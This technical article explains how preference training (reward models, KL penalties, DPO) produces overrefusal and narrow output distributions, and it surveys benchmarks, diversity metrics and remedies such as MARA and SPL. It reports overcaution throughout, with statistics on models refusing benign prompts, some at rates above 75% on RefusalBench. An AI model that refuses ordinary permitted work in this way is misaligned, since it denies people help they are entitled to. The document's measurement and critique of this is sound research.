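# Reducing overrefusal and narrow output distributions in preference-trained AI models

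## Preference training, refusals and output diversity: terms and measures

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline requests that could lead to serious harm. A central part of this further training is preference training, in which people or other models compare two or more answers to a prompt, and the developer adjusts the model toward those rated better.

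Preference-trained models commonly have two problems. One is overrefusal, which means refusing a request that the model's own policy would allow it to answer. The other is mode collapse, which occurs when a model's output distribution (the probabilities it assigns to all the answers it could give to a prompt) concentrates on one or a few kinds of answer although many would be acceptable.

The harmless prompt "How can I kill two hours at an airport?" can illustrate both overrefusal and narrow output distributions. A model might refuse it because it contains the word "kill", or might give the same few answers each time even though there are dozens of decent ones.

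### How preference training works

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a standard pipeline of three stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, the developer collects good answers to many prompts and trains the model to predict them. For the airport prompt, a good answer might suggest walking the length of the terminal and then reading at a quiet gate. The resulting model already behaves like an assistant, and it is the reference point for the later stages.

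The next stage produces a reward model, a separate model that predicts how highly an answer would be rated. Suppose the assistant gives two answers to the airport prompt. Answer A proposes a day pass to a lounge and a film. Answer B says only that airports offer many activities. An annotator picks A. From many thousands of such choices the developer trains the reward model to take in a prompt and an answer and to put out a number, r. The Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to the choices:

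P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The formula depends only on the difference, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

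The formula assumes that everyone judges answers on the same scale of quality. Raheja and Pochhi point out that people's preferences are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) and that annotators differ. For example, a parent with two toddlers and a consultant with a laptop will rank airport suggestions differently. According to work that the survey cites, annotators have to rank three or more answers to reveal that groups with different preferences exist, because choices between two answers cannot show this.

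In the third stage the developer applies reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. It does not chase the score alone, however. The quantity it maximises is, on average over prompts and answers,

r(answer) − β · log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model assigned to it. The logarithm of π/π_ref, averaged over the model's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, so the second term is called the KL penalty. If the reference model proposed the lounge in 1% of its answers and the new model proposes it in 50%, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. With β set to 0.1, the lounge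 answer then loses 0.39 points of reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

Developers want this penalty because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a model that optimises hard against it can end up with answers that score well and read badly. The penalty also protects variety. With no penalty at all, Raheja and Pochhi explain, the best policy under the objective gives the single top-scoring answer every time. (The survey's introduction attributes mode collapse to overly strong KL penalties, which is hard to square with that result.)

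Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, and DPO uses it to express the reward through the model's own probabilities, as β · log(π/π_ref). Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that the developer can compute directly on a pair:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β · log[π(B)/π_ref(B)] )

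The loss falls when the lounge answer gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the empty answer does. DPO is simpler to run because it needs only a fixed set of pairs and no fresh answers. However, the KL constraint holds at the ideal solution but does not actively restrain the model during training. Raheja and Pochhi say this is why DPO overfits more easily than reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty.

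Preference training treats a refusal as one more possible answer. When annotators prefer "I can't help with that" to instructions for a crime, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. This training produces a refusal boundary, the line between requests the model answers and requests it declines. Developers can also adjust that boundary deliberately. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on examples that reason through the company's refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on both benign and harmful queries "to improve the refusal boundary".

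### Why the two problems are separate

An assistant can overrefuse and still have a wide output distribution. It might refuse the airport prompt because of the word "kill", yet suggest naps, museums, phone calls, a proper meal and many other things over twenty tries when asked how to spend two hours at an airport. A second assistant might have no problem with refusals but a narrow output distribution, answering both versions of the question every time and always suggesting a stroll, a coffee and some reading.

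A refusal rate is the share of responses, across many prompts, that are labeled as refusals. A diversity score measures how much multiple responses to the same prompt differ from each other. If a model refuses a prompt twenty times with the same stock sentence, its diversity on that prompt is as low as it can be, so the refusals have to be excluded before measuring how varied its advice is. A training method that reduces refusals may also leave the advice as uniform as before.

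### Measuring overrefusal

The usual way to measure overrefusal is to collect prompts that look dangerous but are not, send them to a model and count the refusals. *XSTest* (2023) introduced the approach with 250 hand-written safe prompts in ten categories. It attributes the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. Asked "how to blow up a balloon", one of the Llama models in the test replied that the question was not meaningful, while another explained how. A script that searches for "I can't help with that" would not count the first reply as a refusal, so the measured refusal rate depends on the grader.

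Later benchmarks are much larger. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues) uses an automated pipeline to rewrite toxic prompts into safe ones that a model is likely to reject by mistake. It contains 80,000 prompts in ten categories, about 1,000 of them hard even for strong models, and was used to test 32 models. FORTRESS, a benchmark on national security and public safety, pairs adversarial prompts with benign versions that test for overrefusal. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 31,920 benign medical prompts close to the boundary. Models that developers had optimised for safety frequently refused up to 80% of the prompts in the "Hard" group. The benchmark also grades the quality of safe-completions, which a count of refusals cannot measure. A safe-completion gives as much help as the safety policy allows, in place of a full answer or a bare refusal.

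Most of these tests use a single message, which is easier than real conversation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses 30 scenarios, such as a fantasy game or an ethics seminar, each with 20 prompts that are safe within the scenario. The model Qwen2-VL refused around 70% of the time in these longer exchanges.

These percentages mean little alone, because a model can refuse all harmful requests by refusing everything, or reach an overrefusal rate of zero by answering everything. Cui and colleagues therefore included 600 toxic prompts as a check. Researchers also often report the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer.

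In the single-message part of Yuan and colleagues' study, which used 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, DeepSeek-R1 wholly or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and refused 81.3% of the unsafe ones. Llama-3.3 refused 5.4% and 83.75%, respectively. Qwen2-VL refused the most unsafe prompts, 90.85%, but also far more of the safe ones, given as 27.4% in the paper's table and 57.2% in its text. These results are consistent with a trade-off between refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones, but they come from only a few models of very different design and do not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable.

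### A worked case: RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark, handles this problem better than most. (An unrelated benchmark from EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, has the same name.) The biology benchmark tests 19 models, as they stood in May 2026, on 141 protein design prompts in 47 matched bundles of three. The prompts in a bundle share a task but differ in target. One bundle asks for a protocol to design a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor (benign), a protein of the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) or a bacterial toxin on the US list of controlled agents (dual-use). If a model answers the benign prompt and refuses the one about the toxin, the type of task cannot explain the difference. The team ran every prompt five times on every model, and a panel of three other models labelled the responses.

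Another 15 prompts, which are not part of the bundles, request practical help in making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. The team holds that a well-aligned model should refuse these at least 95% of the time, and eight of the 19 models did. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. Llama 3.3 refused none of the benign prompts, so it would look excellent without this check.

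To combine the two sides, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = share of the prompts to be refused that the model refuses − share of benign prompts that it refuses

A perfect J is 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing gets 0. In the paper's main version, the prompts a model should refuse are the dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of those and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.787, the best of any model. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate, 94.6%, but its J is 0.038 because it refused 91.5% of the benign prompts, almost as many as the 95.3% of dual-use prompts it refused.

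The paper also computes J with the 15 should-refuse prompts in place of the dual-use ones, and for some models the result changes completely:

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Should-refuse refused | J (dual-use) | J (should-refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
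| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks near the top on one version of the discrimination measure but does poorly on the other. The team prefers the dual-use version because telling matched prompts apart is harder and matters more for biosecurity. But the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so a developer whose policy permits that research would count refusing them as a mistake. The should-refuse version therefore seems safer for judging overrefusal, even though it uses only 15 prompts. The project's public leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, also uses the should-refuse version but wrongly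 labels it the paper's headline metric.

The leaderboard has since added Claude Opus 4.8, which a partly different panel of judges graded. It is the ninth model that reliably refuses the dangerous prompts. All nine refuse those prompts at almost the same rate, but their refusal rates on benign prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the benign prompts, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Both refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals had no benefit measurable on this benchmark.

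These figures are limited evidence about training because the team reached the models through public interfaces, where a refusal may have come from a separate filter rather than the model. For Anthropic's models, 99.8% of the refusals carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models used a few standard templates. Refusal is also a crude label. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial, hedged help on 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and J does not measure whether that help was harmless.

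### Developers' own figures

Developers report on refusals in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The claims from late 2026 are favourable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, states in its summary that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones and claims a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card describes "low unjustified refusals" and gives its results as changes from the previous model, not as absolute rates.

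The cards also contain pairs of results in which a model did well on one measure and poorly on the other, so either result alone would be misleading. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, with the company's additional production safeguards switched off. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of helping with benign and dual-use security work, but the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, from June, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also overrefused more.

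For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* quotes the card's refusal rate of 0.23% on benign requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. In RefusalBench, Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of benign prompts, a rate roughly 140 times as high. Both figures can be correct, because Anthropic's internal set and RefusalBench's protein design tasks contain very different requests, and RefusalBench may also have triggered filters. An overrefusal rate applies to a particular set of prompts, so a rate from one developer's card is weak evidence of how its model compares with a competitor's.

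### Measuring diversity

To find out how varied a model's answers are, researchers sample many responses to one prompt and compare them. The simplest measures are lexical and count how many distinct words, or distinct sequences of two or three words, occur across the responses, as a share of the total. These measures take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but they only measure wording. For example, "Read a novel" and "get through some chapters of that book you packed" give the same advice with almost no words in common. The relevant property for the airport prompt is semantic diversity, which is how much the answers differ in meaning.

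Researchers use embeddings to compare the meanings of answers. A second model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called a vector, and answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The average dissimilarity over all pairs of answers is then a diversity score. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) points out that this average often lies within a fixed interval, such as 0 to 1. As a result, scores bunch up near the top. If 100 answers fall into equally common kinds, with total similarity within a kind and none between kinds, the average dissimilarity is about 0.51 for two kinds, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for fifty. Going from ten kinds to fifty is a large gain in variety, but it raises the score by only about 0.08.

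The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, avoids this by giving an effective number of distinct answers. As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) lays out the calculation, it begins with a table of the similarity of every answer to every other, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. Dividing the table by its trace, the sum of the entries on its diagonal, which here equals the number of answers n, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1. These eigenvalues, λ, can therefore stand in for probabilities. Roughly speaking, each is the weight of one independent direction in which the answers vary. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

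Vendi = exp( −Σ λ · log λ )

If two of four answers to the airport prompt say "read" and two say "nap", the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, the entropy is log 2, and the score is 2. The 100 answers above would score 2, 10 and 50. The score is lower when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 answers say "read" and ten say "nap", it drops to about 1.4, which reflects how rarely the model gives the second answer. The score ranges from 1, when all answers are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

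A Vendi score depends on the researcher's choice of similarity function and number of samples. If the function compares words, paraphrases count as different answers, so the score measures lexical diversity. The score cannot exceed the number of samples, so a score of 8 from ten answers describes a very different model than a score of 8 from a thousand. The score also doesn't measure quality. Twenty strings of unrelated nonsense could score close to 20, so careful studies rate answer quality as well as diversity.

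## How the training objective turns a slight preference into a near-certain answer

Developers use the KL penalty partly to protect variety in a model's answers. But at the strengths they usually choose, for many prompts a model that perfectly optimized the training objective would still give the same answer almost every time, even where raters only slightly preferred it. This follows from the formula for the optimal policy.

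### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the model's KL divergence from the reference model. Now define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J cancels π_ref and leaves the identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also sets out:

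J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The penalised reward J is therefore highest when the model π equals π*. DPO has the same optimum.

The first factor in π*, π_ref(y), is the probability the answer had before preference training, so the reference model's tendencies carry over. The second, exp(r(y)/β), grows exponentially with the reward. With β at 0.1, scoring 0.1 higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds against it by about 2.7, and scoring 1 higher multiplies them by about 22,000.

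Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and gives the odds between them, however many other answers exist:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

### How 60 to 40 becomes 98 to 2

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to suggest reading or a nap to someone with a two-hour wait at an airport, and 60% of raters prefer the reading answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60 to 40 split corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The optimal policy's odds of suggesting reading over a nap are then 1.5^(1/β) to 1.

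If β is 1, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1, and the trained model suggests reading 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, about 58 to 1, and the model suggests reading 98% of the time. If the two answers have nothing in common, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the Vendi score (the effective number of distinct answers) from 1.96 to 1.09.

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the same result from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. They prove that if a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the optimal policy gives that answer with probability proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β). They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the population's preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. With β at 0.1, an 80 to 20 split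 becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

Whether this amplification is harmful depends on why raters disagree. If 60% of them recognise a correct answer and 40% make a mistake, amplifying the majority helps, much as a vote would, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they train on, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that is probably noise. But whether to read or nap is a matter of taste, and the formula amplifies the majority preference in the same way whether the disagreement comes from taste or error.

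The formula also applies to refusals in the same way as to advice. If 60% of raters preferred that a model refuse a borderline request, the optimal policy would refuse it 98% of the time. Researchers would have to measure refusals to test this prediction.

### Equal rewards leave the rarer answer rare

Now suppose raters like both answers equally, but reading is ten times as likely as a nap under the reference model. The reward gap is zero, so the exponential factor is 1 and the optimal odds are 10 to 1 at every value of β. Lowering β gives the reward more weight, but it doesn't make the nap more likely.

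GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that equal rewards are standard in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and usually gives 1 to a correct one and 0 to a wrong one. Training therefore never makes an unusual correct solution to a maths problem more likely relative to the usual one.

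β does affect the outcome when the rarer answer also scores higher. If 60% of raters prefer the nap, and the reference model still favours reading by 10 to 1, the two are equally likely at β = ln 1.5 / ln 10, or about 0.18. At β = 1 reading leads by about 7 to 1, and at β = 0.1 the nap leads by about 6 to 1. With dozens of good answers, different pairs generally balance at different values, so no single β can make them all common.

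Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model is so lopsided that minority preferences practically disappear. If the reference model favoured reading by 99 to 1, then even at β = 1 the trained model would suggest reading about 98.5% of the time, although 60% of raters preferred the nap. This happens even with a perfect reward model, so it is separate from any narrowing that comes from the raters' own biases. (Raheja and Pochhi apply the term to training without a penalty, which is a different situation.)

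Xiao and colleagues tested how unevenly real reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, divide probability between two random responses to the same prompt. One response usually had almost all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The team suspects length is the cause, because a text's probability is a product with one term for each word or part of a word, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

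This is weaker evidence of narrow advice than it may appear, because the comparison is between exact texts. There are thousands of ways to write "take a nap", and the probability of that advice is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Two texts can therefore have very different probabilities even when the suggestions they make are about equally common.

### Why forward KL is not a cure

One proposed remedy is to replace the reverse KL divergence in the standard penalty with the forward KL divergence. Reverse KL averages log(π/π_ref) over answers from the model in training, while forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over answers from the reference model. Researchers often describe minimising reverse KL as "mode seeking" and minimising forward KL as "mass covering", so a forward penalty seems like a way to keep many kinds of answer.

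GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. The intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a target with two peaks. The bell curve cannot match both peaks, so the choice of divergence determines whether it settles on one or stretches across the two. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks under either divergence. Also, the penalty measures distance from the reference model, not from the target. Changing the penalty therefore changes the target itself, which becomes

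π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. When two answers have equal rewards, their odds are still the reference odds. When the rewards differ and β is small, Λ is only just above the highest reward, so the top answer has a tiny denominator and gets most of the probability. Applied to the 60 to 40 example with an indifferent reference model, the two formulas give these shares for reading:

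| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The forward penalty is gentler, but at low β the result is much the same. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for f-divergences, the wider family that includes both penalties, because the reference probability remains as a factor in the solution.

Some researchers dispute that the type of divergence is secondary. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL as a remedy for lost diversity. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the problem to reverse KL's mode-seeking behaviour and proposes DMPO, which approximately minimises forward KL. However, DMPO also changes the target distribution, building a new one from a group of sampled answers, so good results from DMPO would not show that a forward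 KL penalty is enough on its own.

### Adjusting the reward: MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to choose a better target directly. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards in each batch of sampled answers before an otherwise ordinary training step. It selects all answers that score above a threshold, and among these it takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

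r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

and the rest keep their original rewards. In the 10 to 1 example with equal rewards of 1 and β at 0.1, reading is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The nap gets 1 + 0.1 · ln 10, or about 1.23. The extra 0.23 multiplies the nap's odds by ten, which exactly cancels its disadvantage, so the optimal policy gives the two answers equally often.

MARA makes all answers above the threshold equally likely, even when some are better than others. In the 60 to 40 example, the split would be 50 to 50. If the reward model wrongly gives a bizarre answer a high score, MARA will promote that answer because the reference model rarely gives it.

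In the simplest experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Many MARA runs produced both numbers almost equally often while still learning the required format.

The second experiment is closer to ordinary use of a chatbot. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a reward model, and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two reinforcement learning algorithms that judge each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. They then sampled ten answers to each of a set of test prompts and scored quality with a different reward model:

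| Method | Quality | Variety of wording | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and made wording more varied, but it did not improve semantic diversity, which fell below its starting value under every method. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose noticeably only with the forward penalty, and that gain over GRPO (0.66) is less than twice its standard error. GRPO and RLOO had barely reduced this number, so MARA had little collapse to prevent on this measure.

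The team added MARA to REINVENT, an algorithm that trains language models to write the formulas of candidate drug molecules. With a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, the average number of unique molecules scoring at least 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. Measures of broader structural variety stayed about the same. The gain depended on tuning. On the second task, with a stricter threshold and a different setting, plain REINVENT found more molecules than REINVENT with MARA (1,488 versus 1,404).

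### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

Another approach, Xiao and colleagues' "preference matching" objective, removes the reference model by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Its optimal policy reproduces the raters' split exactly, so if raters are split 60 to 40 between two answers, the model's probabilities for them are also split 60 to 40.

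In practice, applying the entropy bonus to all possible answers failed to produce human-like text. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity (roughly, how unpredictable each next piece of text is) was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. Almost all possible strings of text are nonsense, and the reference model makes them improbable. The team therefore applied the entropy bonus only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability. This reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B.

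Slocum and colleagues keep both ingredients and weight them separately. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy (how improbable the model's answers are under the reference model) minus the entropy of the model's own distribution. The standard penalty uses the same weight, β, for both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy its own weight, α:

average reward + α · entropy − β · cross-entropy

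The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). Setting α equal to β gives the standard method. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the 60 to 40 preference keeps its odds of 1.5 to 1, and a reference advantage of 10 to 1 shrinks to 10^0.1, or about 1.3 to 1. The same exponent also shrinks the reference model's advantage for sense over nonsense, which may be one reason quality declines when α is large. The team found that SPL works best with α between β and 1.

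The ratio α/β acts like a temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random when raised. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities of each next piece of text separately, so one bad choice can spoil the rest of the answer. SPL flattens the probabilities of whole answers and preserves their ranking. When Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, a DPO model often reused the name Dr. Amelia. At an ordinary temperature of 1.4, the names varied more, but some stories degenerated into fragments of code. SPL varied the stories while damaging the text much less.

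For a larger test, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity, including differences in meaning and in viewpoint. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it beat every sampling method they tried. Raising α to get more variety still eventually lowered quality.

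That trade-off was worthwhile on hard mathematics problems, though standard DPO did best on easy and medium ones. On the hard problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, SPL did 10% better than standard DPO when each model had 128 attempts. SPL needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result at 128. A model that repeats its most likely method gains little from extra attempts if that method is wrong.

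### From the optimum to a real training run

These formulas all describe the optimum, and a real training run stops before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, but point out that doing so cannot remove the bias, because training still moves toward a biased target.

Stopping training early also does not guarantee more variety than the optimum has. In the experiment with 1 and 2, the rewards were equal, so the optimum would have kept the starting odds between the numbers. Instead, nearly every ordinary run settled on one number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured, but sometimes 2. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also contrasts the theoretical optimum with the collapse that researchers observe in training.

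Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A model learns only from the answers it samples, so common answers get more updates. In their simplified setting, which has no KL penalty, the log of the odds between answers i and j changes at the rate

p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model suggests reading 50% of the time, a nap 5% of the time and something useless 45% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.55, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.45. The push toward reading is 0.225 and the push toward the nap is 0.0225, so reading pulls further ahead even though the two are equally good.

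Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which seems too strong a claim for models trained with a KL penalty. The drift slows as the useless answers disappear, because the advantages of the good answers then approach zero. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back toward the optimum, but only weakly when β is small.

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the fraction of sampled answers that match it. If eight of ten answers are "read" and two are "nap", and each has a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1.25 for "read" and 5 for "nap". On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good end points, the method cut the distance from the ideal distribution by a factor of about nine, but in four dimensions the improvement was only about 29%.

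The method is harder to apply to preference training. Someone has to decide when two pieces of prose count as the same answer. The method also aims for probabilities proportional to the rewards, but a Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero. Scores of 2 and 1 would produce a 2-to-1 split, while scores of 12 and 11, which describe the same preference, would produce a nearly even one.

A low β is even riskier when the reward model makes errors, because the exponential amplifies a mistaken reward gap as much as a real one. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good answers by 0.41, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives that answer 98% of the time, and nothing in the output shows that the preference was an error.

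Some narrowing is desirable, however. A model that stops giving wrong answers has a narrower distribution, but *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that its correct answers can remain just as varied. It proposes a penalty that restrains changes only within the correct answers. This requires a way to tell which answers are correct, which is easy for arithmetic but not for advice about airports.

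If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy under a KL penalty does too, but that probability can be far too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves the first part and concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". In the 80 to 20 example with β at 0.1, though, the model would give the minority's answer about once in a million attempts. In the 60 to 40 example with β at 0.01, it would suggest a nap about once in 400 quadrillion attempts.

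## How raters' taste for familiar text narrows what a model writes

If two answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model. But raters may not reward equally good answers equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias, and that this pushes a model toward the answers it was already most likely to give.

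Zhang and colleagues got the same joke about coffee from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. They also asked one model five times for a joke about cars, and each time it produced the one about a car that got a flat tyre because it "ran over a fork in the road". Many other car jokes are about as good, so quality alone is unlikely to explain the repetition.

The team bases its explanation on psychology. People tend to like things more after seeing them often, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Someone comparing two equally good jokes might therefore pick the one that sounds more familiar.

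### How the bias sharpens the distribution

Zhang and colleagues divide the reward for an answer y into three parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y) + ε

Here r_true is the answer's actual quality. The reference model is a base model, trained only to predict text, and the probability it gives an answer serves as a measure of how familiar the answer is. The number α is the strength of the raters' taste for familiarity. The noise term ε is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer wins.

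Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If all the acceptable answers are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for each, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref(y)^γ. Without typicality bias, α is 0 and γ is 1, so the odds between answers are the same as in the base model. With typicality bias, weakening the KL penalty by lowering β widens the gap between equally good answers. Suppose α is 0.1 and the base model is ten times as likely to suggest reading at the airport as napping. If β is 0.1, γ is 2 and the odds become 100 to 1. If β is 0.01, γ is 11 and the odds become 100 billion to 1.

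A better reward model would not help, because a model that predicts raters' preferences perfectly also predicts their preference for familiar text. More data from the same kind of raters would not help either, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such effects persist as preference datasets grow.

### The evidence from preference data

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They calculated each answer's likelihood under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see whether the likelier answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

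Raters favored more typical answers. The estimate of α, the weight on typicality, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation less typical than its competitor had roughly a 41% chance of winning, compared with 59% for an answer one standard deviation more typical. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

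These estimates may overstate the bias, because equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more predictable than a muddled one, and the regression would count raters' preference for the more helpful answer as a preference for familiar text.

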